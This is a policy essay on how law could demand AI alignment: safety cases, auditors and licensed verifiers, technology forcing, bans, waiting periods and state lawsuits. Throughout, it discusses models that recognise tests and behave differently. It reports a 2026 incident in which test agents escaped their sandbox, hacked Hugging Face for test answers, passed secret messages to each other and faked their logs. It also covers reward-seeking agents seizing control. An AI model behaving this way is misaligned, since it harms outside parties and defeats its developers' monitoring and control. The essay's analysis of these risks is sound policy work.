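In some industries, the operator of a dangerous facility must make a safety case, which is an argument from evidence that the facility is safe enough. Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. If AI developers had to make safety cases, the regulator would not have to think of every test. The developer would have to explain why its evidence supported its claim, and a reviewer could look for gaps in the reasoning.

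A developer might argue that its model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that its safeguards would prevent one, or that the model would not cause one even if it could. Only the last argument is about alignment, and it is the most vulnerable to evaluation awareness, because good behaviour in tests would normally be the main evidence for it. Li and colleagues say that a safety case built on tests the model can recognise must account for the possibility that it behaves differently in use. They recommend publishing a measure of evaluation awareness with each test result, which a regulator could easily require.

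A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. An independent adviser had signed off the work without examining it properly. An AI developer that has already announced a model's release date might be similarly tempted to assume that the model is safe.

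Formal proof would provide the strongest assurance. It uses mathematics to show that a system has a stated property for every input in a defined range, instead of checking a sample. In 2017 researchers proved several properties of experimental neural networks, each with 300 neurons, for avoiding aircraft collisions. Frontier models are vastly larger, which makes proof harder, and a proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. "The program never deletes this file" can be stated exactly, but nobody has an equally exact definition of pursuing a user's aims. Proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as a program that blocks certain commands.

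Kolt and colleagues list two levels of assurance that designers could adopt for legal compliance, formal guarantees or probabilistic ones. A statute requiring a formal guarantee of alignment would in effect ban today's frontier models. Developers could meet a probabilistic standard, but a regulator would have to infer the probability from tests that the models might detect.

### Are some agents impossible to test?

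In 2024 Michael Cohen and colleagues argued in *Science* that safety tests are unreliable for some advanced agents. They considered agents trained through rewards, a method called reinforcement learning, to plan over long periods and collect as much reward as possible. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind could collect more by taking control of whatever supplied the reward and preventing people from taking it back. To find out whether it would, testers would have to give it a real opportunity, and the test could then be catastrophic. If they withheld the opportunity, the agent might realise this and behave well until it had one. The researchers concluded that governments should prohibit developers from building such agents and control the resources needed to build them.

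One possible reply is that training with rewards does not necessarily produce an agent that wants reward, as the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022. On this view, rewards strengthen some of a model's habits and weaken others, and the model may end up with goals unrelated to the reward. If so, the argument in *Science* applies to fewer agents than it seems to. The o3 results count somewhat against this reply because they show a model becoming more responsive to its grader as training continued, though breaking a promise in a coding exercise is far less extreme than seizing control of the grader.

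Another reply is that testers can do more than watch an agent's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed without giving it any dangerous power, and the auditors in Anthropic's exercise found a hidden objective by searching training data. Such methods could provide evidence even about an agent that recognised every test. But nobody has shown that they would work on an agent capable enough to anticipate them, the kind that concerned Cohen and colleagues.

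The argument therefore gives a regulator more reason to worry as models improve, because a passed test becomes hard to interpret. It does not make tests useless now, since a failed test is still informative. If a model deceives its supervisors even when it has reason to think they are watching, a regulator has good grounds to act.

### Auditors and licensed verifiers

An alignment mandate would need people to do this work. The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, assign them different jobs:

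| | Illinois auditor | FRONTIER Act verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the developer complied with its framework and disclosure duties? | Are the developer's safeguards adequate for the catastrophic risk? |
| Guaranteed access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the assessment |
| Who hires them | The developer | The developer |
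| How often they report | Every year | At least every six months |
| Licence | None required | From the Commerce Department |

An Illinois auditor mainly checks procedures. The auditor could confirm that a developer ran the deception tests its framework promised, but would not have to check whether the model had recognised them as tests. The Illinois General Assembly text guarantees access to "materials" but does not mention staff or systems, so a developer could dispute an auditor's right to run the model.

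The audit covers the whole section of the act that contains the framework duty, so it also covers that section's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who found that a developer had publicly called a model safe while its own researchers doubted the tests might have to report it. But the act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that believed its own tests would usually be exempt.

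The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have developed over decades for company accounts. No comparable standards exist for AI safety. Auditors must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but no official has to approve them. The developer sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report, so the state does not automatically see everything the auditors find.

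The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have to judge the safeguards themselves. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new models. This would allow outsiders to check a developer's safety claims using different methods from the developer's own. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls such checks robustness assessments.

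The verifiers would also have stronger rights of access. The U.S. House bill lets a developer impose only security rules "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential information, and the verifier must report any material limit on what it could see. The bill does not name weights or training data, but Anthropic's exercise suggests that a verifier could reasonably call them necessary. A developer that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

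Even so, these verifiers would not certify that a model was aligned, since a misaligned model with strong safeguards could satisfy them. They would consider evidence of misalignment, but treat misalignment as only one source of risk. They must also describe anything that prevents a thorough assessment. A verifier in the position of the evaluator that refused to assess a frontier model could therefore report that it did not know whether the model was safe, but the bill does not specify what should happen after such a report.

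Under both measures the developer chooses and hires its examiner, so an examiner that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result. The federal bill applies the same rule to its separate compliance audits, but its section on verifiers contains no such rule. The Commerce Department would have to write conflict-of-interest requirements, and a government watchdog would report each year on whether verifiers were independent.

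There is good evidence that the way auditors are hired affects what they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. A government could assign and pay AI verifiers in the same way. Rechecking their work would be harder, because a second pollution reading shows whether the first was honest, whereas two honest verifiers could disagree about a model.

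The bill would make verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct led to death or serious physical injury. Without some protection, verifiers might be unable to get insurance and so refuse the work. But with this immunity, the main penalty for careless work would be losing their licence.

The Commerce Department would have to revoke a licence if the verifier's plan was materially misleading, or if the verifier departed seriously from it, lost its independence or failed in its duties under the act. A verifier could also lose its licence for failing to flag inadequate safeguards. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* warns that audits can create false confidence and that developers may tailor their systems to pass them. The threat of revocation gives verifiers a reason to guard against both problems.

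The department must also revoke a licence if new technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete. If models became so good at recognising tests that behavioural evaluations revealed almost nothing, every verifier that relied on them could lose its licence at about the same time. Officials would then have to either leave developers with no licensed verifier to hire or accept assessments they knew were unreliable.

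## Can a law demand what developers do not yet know how to do?

With better tests, a regulator could determine whether a system complied with an alignment mandate, but developers still would not know how to build one that did. No known method guarantees alignment, least of all in a system more capable than the people supervising it. A law that required developers to achieve alignment could therefore demand the impossible, which the legal philosopher Lon Fuller counted among the ways lawmakers can fail to make law at all. Lawmakers could require a specific technique instead, but they might choose a bad one and force every developer to spend money on it.

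Whether a law demands the impossible depends on how it words the duty. A developer might be unable to obey an order to build an aligned superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human abilities, by 2030. But it can always obey an order not to release a system until it has shown that the system is aligned, because it can keep the system off the market. The company could still comply even if doing so put it out of business and deprived the public of a useful product.

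### Forcing technology

Governments have demanded unproven technology before. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, define technology forcing as a regulator's strategy of setting a standard that existing technology cannot meet. Their examples include the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. Lawmakers knew the technology did not yet exist, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history from MECA, a trade association for makers of emission controls.

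The Act let William Ruckelshaus, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), suspend the 1975 standards for one year if this was essential to the public interest, the companies had made good-faith efforts, and effective technology was not available. Five manufacturers applied in 1972, and he refused them all. Four appealed, and in February 1973 a federal court told him to reconsider. The court found that the carmakers had shown the technology was unavailable and that the EPA had not rebutted their evidence, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973).

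Ruckelshaus granted the delay that April (decision reproduced in Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency*, 1973). But he set interim standards and made them stricter in California, which bought about a tenth of new cars. He expected manufacturers to need catalytic converters, which clean exhaust through chemical reactions, on every passenger car they sent there, and to learn to mass-produce the converters before fitting them nationwide.

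By 1977 the EPA and Congress had extended the deadline three times, and carmakers were still not ready. They faced shutting down production lines that summer, and lobbied Congress alongside the car workers' union for more time and weaker standards. Environmental Law Reporter's *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977) sets out the compromise. The figures are in grams per mile:

| Pollutant | Car without controls | Original target | Original model year | Standard after the 1977 compromise |
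|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 | 1975 | 0.41 from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 | 1975 | 3.4 from 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1976 | 1.0 from 1981 |

Congress kept the 0.4-gram limit on nitrogen oxides only as a research objective, and did not make it binding until the 1990s. The industry missed every original deadline. Even so, the 1981 standards for the other two pollutants were about 95% below the emissions of a car without controls, and most new cars had converters from 1975. The target worked partly because the government also changed the fuel. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* notes that lead ruins converters, so the EPA required unleaded petrol in cars that had them.

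Technology forcing does not always work this quickly. Gerard and Lave compare the emissions law with a 1969 federal plan to require airbags, and argue that how regulators implement such policies strongly affects whether the technology spreads. Airbags did not become mandatory in all new American cars until the late 1990s.

The comparison between car emissions and AI is weakest on measurement. An inspector can measure a car's tailpipe emissions in grams per mile, which gives engineers a number to reduce and lets courts enforce a limit. No instrument measures alignment, and a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

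Carmakers may also have been closer to a solution than AI developers are, since nobody has a prototype of an aligned superintelligence. Ruckelshaus wrote in 1973 that some alternative engines could already achieve the cuts, and much of the argument about converters was over whether companies could mass-produce them in time.

The consequences of failure differ too. Each delay in the 1970s meant more air pollution, which damaged people's health but did not threaten everyone at once. The appeals court thought wrongly refusing a delay was riskier than wrongly granting one, because a refusal could do grave economic harm. If a waiver allowed an AI developer to release a system that might escape human control, a court weighing the same two errors could reach the opposite conclusion.

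In other respects, AI developers may be easier to push than carmakers were. A carmaker that failed the 1978 standard would have had no new cars to sell, so Congress gave way. An AI developer that missed a safety deadline for its new model could keep selling the old one, which makes it easier for a regulator to refuse a waiver. The EPA also learned a lot by making companies justify their requests for delay. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* explains that a legal settlement had barred carmakers from sharing emissions research since 1969, and that the EPA's hearings helped make up for the lost exchange. AI developers keep much of their research secret, so similar hearings could show a regulator which alignment methods work and which companies have neglected them.

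### Proof of safety before release

A legislature could avoid setting a technical target by making each developer prove that its system is safe before release. American pesticide law places a similar burden on manufacturers. When the EPA moved to suspend sales of heptachlor and chlordane, a federal court confirmed that the company defending them bore the burden of proof (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977).

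The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a model can detect when it is being tested, so a verifier cannot tell whether it is safe. The developer can release the model if the state has to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it safe. Putting the burden on developers also gives them a commercial reason to pay for research into better evidence.

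Anthropic, which used to campaign mainly for transparency laws, has moved part of the way towards this position. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments were moving too slowly for the technology. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he proposed compulsory outside testing for risks including loss of control, with a government agency able to block or withdraw a model. He used aircraft inspection as a precedent, but AI inspectors lack the long record of accidents and the good understanding of why failures happen that aircraft inspectors can draw on.

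Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, think that judging models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They argue that companies could therefore carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In theory, a strict burden of proof would solve this problem, because a regulator that could not tell whether a model was safe would have to refuse it. But an agency that refused every application would come under the kind of pressure that Congress faced in 1977, and might start to accept weaker evidence.

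*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments do not pause most new technologies, so people who want a moratorium on AI research must show that its benefits would significantly outweigh its drawbacks. Pesticides and medicines are exceptions because governments decided that a bad product could do enough harm to justify checking it first. The disagreement over strong restrictions on AI is therefore partly about whether AI belongs with these exceptions.

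### Banning superintelligence

Developers can comply with a ban even if they do not know how to build aligned systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Such a ban would put the burden of proof on developers earlier, before they build the system.

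Scientific consensus may take a long time to reach. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that Hinton and Bengio believe AI threatens humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, thinks such fears are ridiculous. Under the statement, continued disagreement would keep the ban in place.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. People who broke the ban or the pause could go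 to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

The bill would ban systems based on what they can do, whether or not they are aligned. That avoids having to measure alignment, but it is still hard to define which systems the ban covers. One part of the definition covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A court could find that the definition already covers models on the market.

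The ban would also leave some of the technical problem unsolved. The new agency would supervise developers as they removed dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command, from AI systems that remained legal. Developers without a reliable way to do this would have to stop using the systems.

The Trump administration objects that a pause would let China overtake the United States. A Treasury official said that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei also opposes a pause, partly because he wants AI's benefits and believes companies can build it safely. Supporters of a ban answer that nobody has yet shown how to do that.

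### Slowing development

Some AI company employees want more time to learn how to build aligned systems. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should already be slowing down, both because AI had begun to help build its own successors faster, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

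He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about alignment from the limited models of the time. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He proposed that outside evaluators first work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Governments would help where competition law hindered such agreements, and would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

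The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him, but President Trump did not. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

On 30 November, Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under one of them, a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of the wait and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

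A waiting period is easy to write into law, and every developer knows how to wait. How much it slowed development would depend on the pace of AI research. Suppose a developer now takes six months to build each generation of models and could do no work on the next one during a 90-day wait. The interval between generations would rise to nine months. If AI later cut the building time to one month, the interval would be four months instead of one. The rule would then prevent most of the acceleration, but new generations would still arrive more often than they do today. In practice, the rule would slow development by less than this, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

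Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI similarly objects in the Common Dreams article that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), supports much of the plan but doubts that the required risk reports and audits would constrain a company determined to evade them. Slower development allows more time for alignment research but does not oblige anyone to do it well, so the case for slowing down depends on how developers would use the time.

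### Alternatives to a mandate

People who doubt that lawmakers can specify alignment have proposed several ways to reduce the risk without mandating alignment. The most familiar is liability, which lets a court decide after harm occurs what the developer should have done, so the legislature never has to name a method. WLRN cites a report that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar are among those revising a bill that would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

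But the same gap in knowledge limits ordinary negligence law, because a company can argue that no known precaution would have prevented the accident. The victim would then have to show that releasing the model at all was unreasonable. Strict liability avoids this argument by making a company pay even if it was careful, but victims still cannot collect more than the company's assets. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe, so that developers pay for the larger risk while they still can. Amodei wants liability to continue alongside regulation, and says that complying with an AI statute should not protect a careless company from being sued.

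Hadfield favours creating institutions that can work out the rules. In 2023, she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described regulatory markets, in which a government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators. They would compete to invent better methods, and might attract more money and talent than a public agency could. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers partly resemble these private regulators. The government would still need to be able to tell whether the outcomes had been achieved. Otherwise, developers might hire the most lenient regulator without anyone noticing.

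Hadfield also proposes a national register of frontier models, as a first step for governments that do not yet know what to require. Developers would tell the government confidentially how large a model is, what data they trained it on, and what they know about its abilities and risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Business customers would face penalties for using unregistered models, so officials could quickly stop businesses from using a model by suspending its registration.

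Society could also prepare for AI systems that nobody has aligned. Anthropic's June proposals include public investment in defences against biological and cyber attacks. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said companies may have to slow down to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Better defences would help against any dangerous model, including one from a developer that ignored the law. They are less useful against dangers that nobody has foreseen, and a system more capable than the people defending against it might find weaknesses faster than those people could fix them.

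Governments that wait until they understand the risks better may wait a long time. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warns that mature research on the subject could easily take decades. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, recommends starting with rough safety practices and revising them often, much as AI companies release and improve their products. Hadfield argues that governments may also learn little while they wait unless they require disclosure, because the people most likely to have the evidence work inside AI companies that bind them to secrecy.

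### Entrenching large companies and poor methods

A mandate could also protect the companies it is meant to restrain. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing, and to strengthen their cybersecurity. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, says the costs could create a "moat" around established developers if the rules came to cover smaller ones. A year earlier, when OpenAI wanted fewer state rules, it told Governor Newsom that young companies often could not absorb compliance costs.

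Kimura added that the safeguards might also be necessary. A company can profit from a rule that the public needs, so its motives do not determine whether the rule is good. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says he signed the July statement because he agreed with it, and that the signatories he knows were sincere too. But sincere employees do not decide what their company lobbies for. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. He challenges the company to support a bill that matches Amodei's essays.

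Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies by exempting them. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That would exempt most start-ups, but it would not help a company growing towards the thresholds.

The Clean Air Act suggests that a performance standard can even help challengers. It limited tailpipe emissions and let manufacturers choose the technology. Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, planned to sell engines in 1975 that needed no catalytic converter, and Ruckelshaus expected California's strict limits to give such engines an early test in the market.

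This flexibility depended on a number that applied to every engine. Without such a number for alignment, lawmakers are likely to fall back on process duties, which can require developers to keep using a method after researchers have found a better one. Lawfare warns that many state and federal bills already treat AI as a static technology, with definitions that may not fit future models. Karnofsky proposes judging companies partly by how often they revise their safety frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they have left open. A regulator could apply the same test to its own rules, but each revision would also give companies a chance to lobby for weaker rules, as carmakers did in 1977.

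## What can the state do when a developer falls short?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The test environment was supposed to have no route to the open internet, but the models got out. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but had not told them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

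About 700 agents took part in the intrusion over roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion and identified its own models as the source only after Hugging Face had detected it and told the FBI, according to a letter to the company from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

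California's SB 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, had been in force for more than six months. But a senior official in that office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

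SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The table applies each one to the July attack.

| Kind of incident | What must happen | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury | No reported theft of weights, and no injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | A cyberattack without human oversight, but no reported damage near $1 billion |
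| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and so demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The first three fail because the attack did too little damage. The models carried out a cyberattack unsupervised and evaded their developer's control, both of which are listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the reported harm fell far short of the definition's thresholds. Under the act's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a fall in a company's share value also does not count as damage.

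The deception clause is harder to dismiss. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported in late August that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. KQED reads the act as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking.

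On that reading, the attack was reportable if the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents breaking into another company while hiding their tracks is some evidence of such a risk, though a developer could argue that stealing test answers falls far short of causing a billion dollars of damage. The researchers published their findings after the August hearing, so officials may not have known about the faked logs when they first formed a view. The emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

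Even a clearer definition would have been of limited use in the first few days. A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and OpenAI had not discovered this one. Hugging Face could have reported it to the state, as members of the public can, but at first it did not know whose models had attacked it.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The first version of New York's RAISE Act probably would have covered it too, because it required developers to report dangerous autonomous behaviour even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

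### Wider definitions

Under the FRONTIER Act, any loss of control would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack to the Commerce Department. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office also mentions no injury requirement for stolen weights.

The bill keeps the exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception, but only in the deception clause. If a model escaped during such a test, the developer would still have to report a loss of control, so the exclusion matters mainly when a model deceives its developer without escaping. A developer might describe a test so broadly, as a search for any "unsafe behaviour", that the exclusion seemed to cover every deception during it. Requiring developers to record beforehand what each test is meant to elicit would make that harder.

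OpenAI asked for a stronger California law on 21 August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That closely describes the Hugging Face attack, and a duty to monitor addresses OpenAI's failure to notice it. But the wording does not cover an agent that disables its developer's own monitoring and harms nobody else. It also does not mention reporting incidents to the state, which Hugging Face's chief executive had called for on 3 August.

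With only days left in California's legislative session, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time, and none appears to have passed. On 10 November, Singer and colleagues were still urging the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### California's suit against OpenAI

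Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint makes two claims under laws that apply to any business, and does not depend on the definition of a critical safety incident.

One claim is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The other is public nuisance, the traditional legal action against conduct that harms a whole community, such as a factory polluting a river. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs the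 tests' social value.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents support the state's argument that the July attack was foreseeable, though they were not 80 cyberattacks. Bonta wants injunctions, the return of any money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties.

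OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. The objection is weaker as a legal defence, because a company can create a nuisance even if its competitors do the same, and a problem known to the whole industry is easier to foresee. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri also told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

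No court has ruled on either claim. In the latest public statement on the case, made on 22 November, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

Courts have ruled both ways in earlier nuisance cases. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous, and they later agreed to pay $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. California's case against OpenAI is closer to a traditional nuisance than either, because it concerns an activity the company itself carried out and failed to contain. But the state still has to show a danger to the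 public at large, and the best-documented victim is one company.

SB 53 lets the Attorney General recover civil penalties but doesn't provide for a court order to make a developer change its practices. The state can seek such an order under the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law, and SB 53 expressly preserves the remedies in other laws. The FRONTIER Act would displace SB 53's main duties but preserve general state laws, so suits like this one, brought under general law, could become a state's main way to act against a frontier developer.

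These suits are an imperfect substitute for a mandate. Bonta filed his four months after the attack, and a judgment may take years. Until then, other developers will not know how securely they must run a test. The judge would also have to weigh the danger of OpenAI's testing against its social value. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would weigh a model's benefits against its risks in much the same way, but they would have technical staff and regular access to the company, which the judge would not.

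The law also limits what the judge could order. An injunction must state specifically what the defendant has to do, because disobeying it can be contempt of court. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate its test environments, have staff watch the agents and notify the state of escapes, but an order to "build aligned models" would be too vague to enforce. If California wins, OpenAI may have to contain its models better. That would be valuable, but it could leave the models' tendency to cheat on tests unchanged.

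Other states have taken the same approach. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August come from states without a frontier safety law. They said the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, told it to preserve evidence, and asked it to stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it controlled them. Stopping the tests would prevent another escape of this kind, but it would also leave OpenAI knowing less about the hacking ability of models it was about to release.

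*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October over the risks ChatGPT poses to children and other vulnerable users. Florida had already sued, with claims including negligence and strict liability (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). Consumer law fits these cases more naturally than it fits the attack on Hugging Face, because they concern a product that people used, while the attack involved an unreleased model that nobody had bought or used.

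### What the penalties amount to

The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $109 million a day. The table shows how long OpenAI would need to earn each maximum penalty at that rate, except for the European fine, which depends on the previous year's revenue.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant | 2 seconds |
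| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $1 million per violation per day | 13 minutes for each day |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day | 2.2 hours for each day |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary duties | $2 million per day | 26 minutes for each day |
| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency orders | $20 million per day | 4.4 hours for each day |
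| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days of the previous year's revenue |

OpenAI was losing money, so these fines would hurt it more than a comparison with its revenue suggests. Still, only the European fine increases as the company grows.

The $2,500 penalty applies to each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts them. Counting 80 escapes would make it $200,000 for each defendant, while counting all 17,000 actions against Hugging Face would make it $42.5 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, under this law and a related one on advertising. The total was that high because the company had sent out so many misleading communications. OpenAI's statements about safety also reached a great many people, so the claim that it misled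 the public could bring larger penalties than the attack itself.

Small penalties are a particular problem for a duty to report, because a company may expect to stay silent without being caught. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lost business, and there is a one in five chance that the incident would come out anyway. If it did, the developer would lose the same business and pay SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. Silence would therefore cost $10.2 million on average. The fine would have to rise to $200 million for the two choices to cost the same.

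The state could instead make exposure more likely. At a 98% chance of exposure, the present fine would be almost enough. SB 53 tries to do this by protecting employees who work on safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that their company has violated the act or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. A protected employee could warn the state about a danger that the company had no duty to report.

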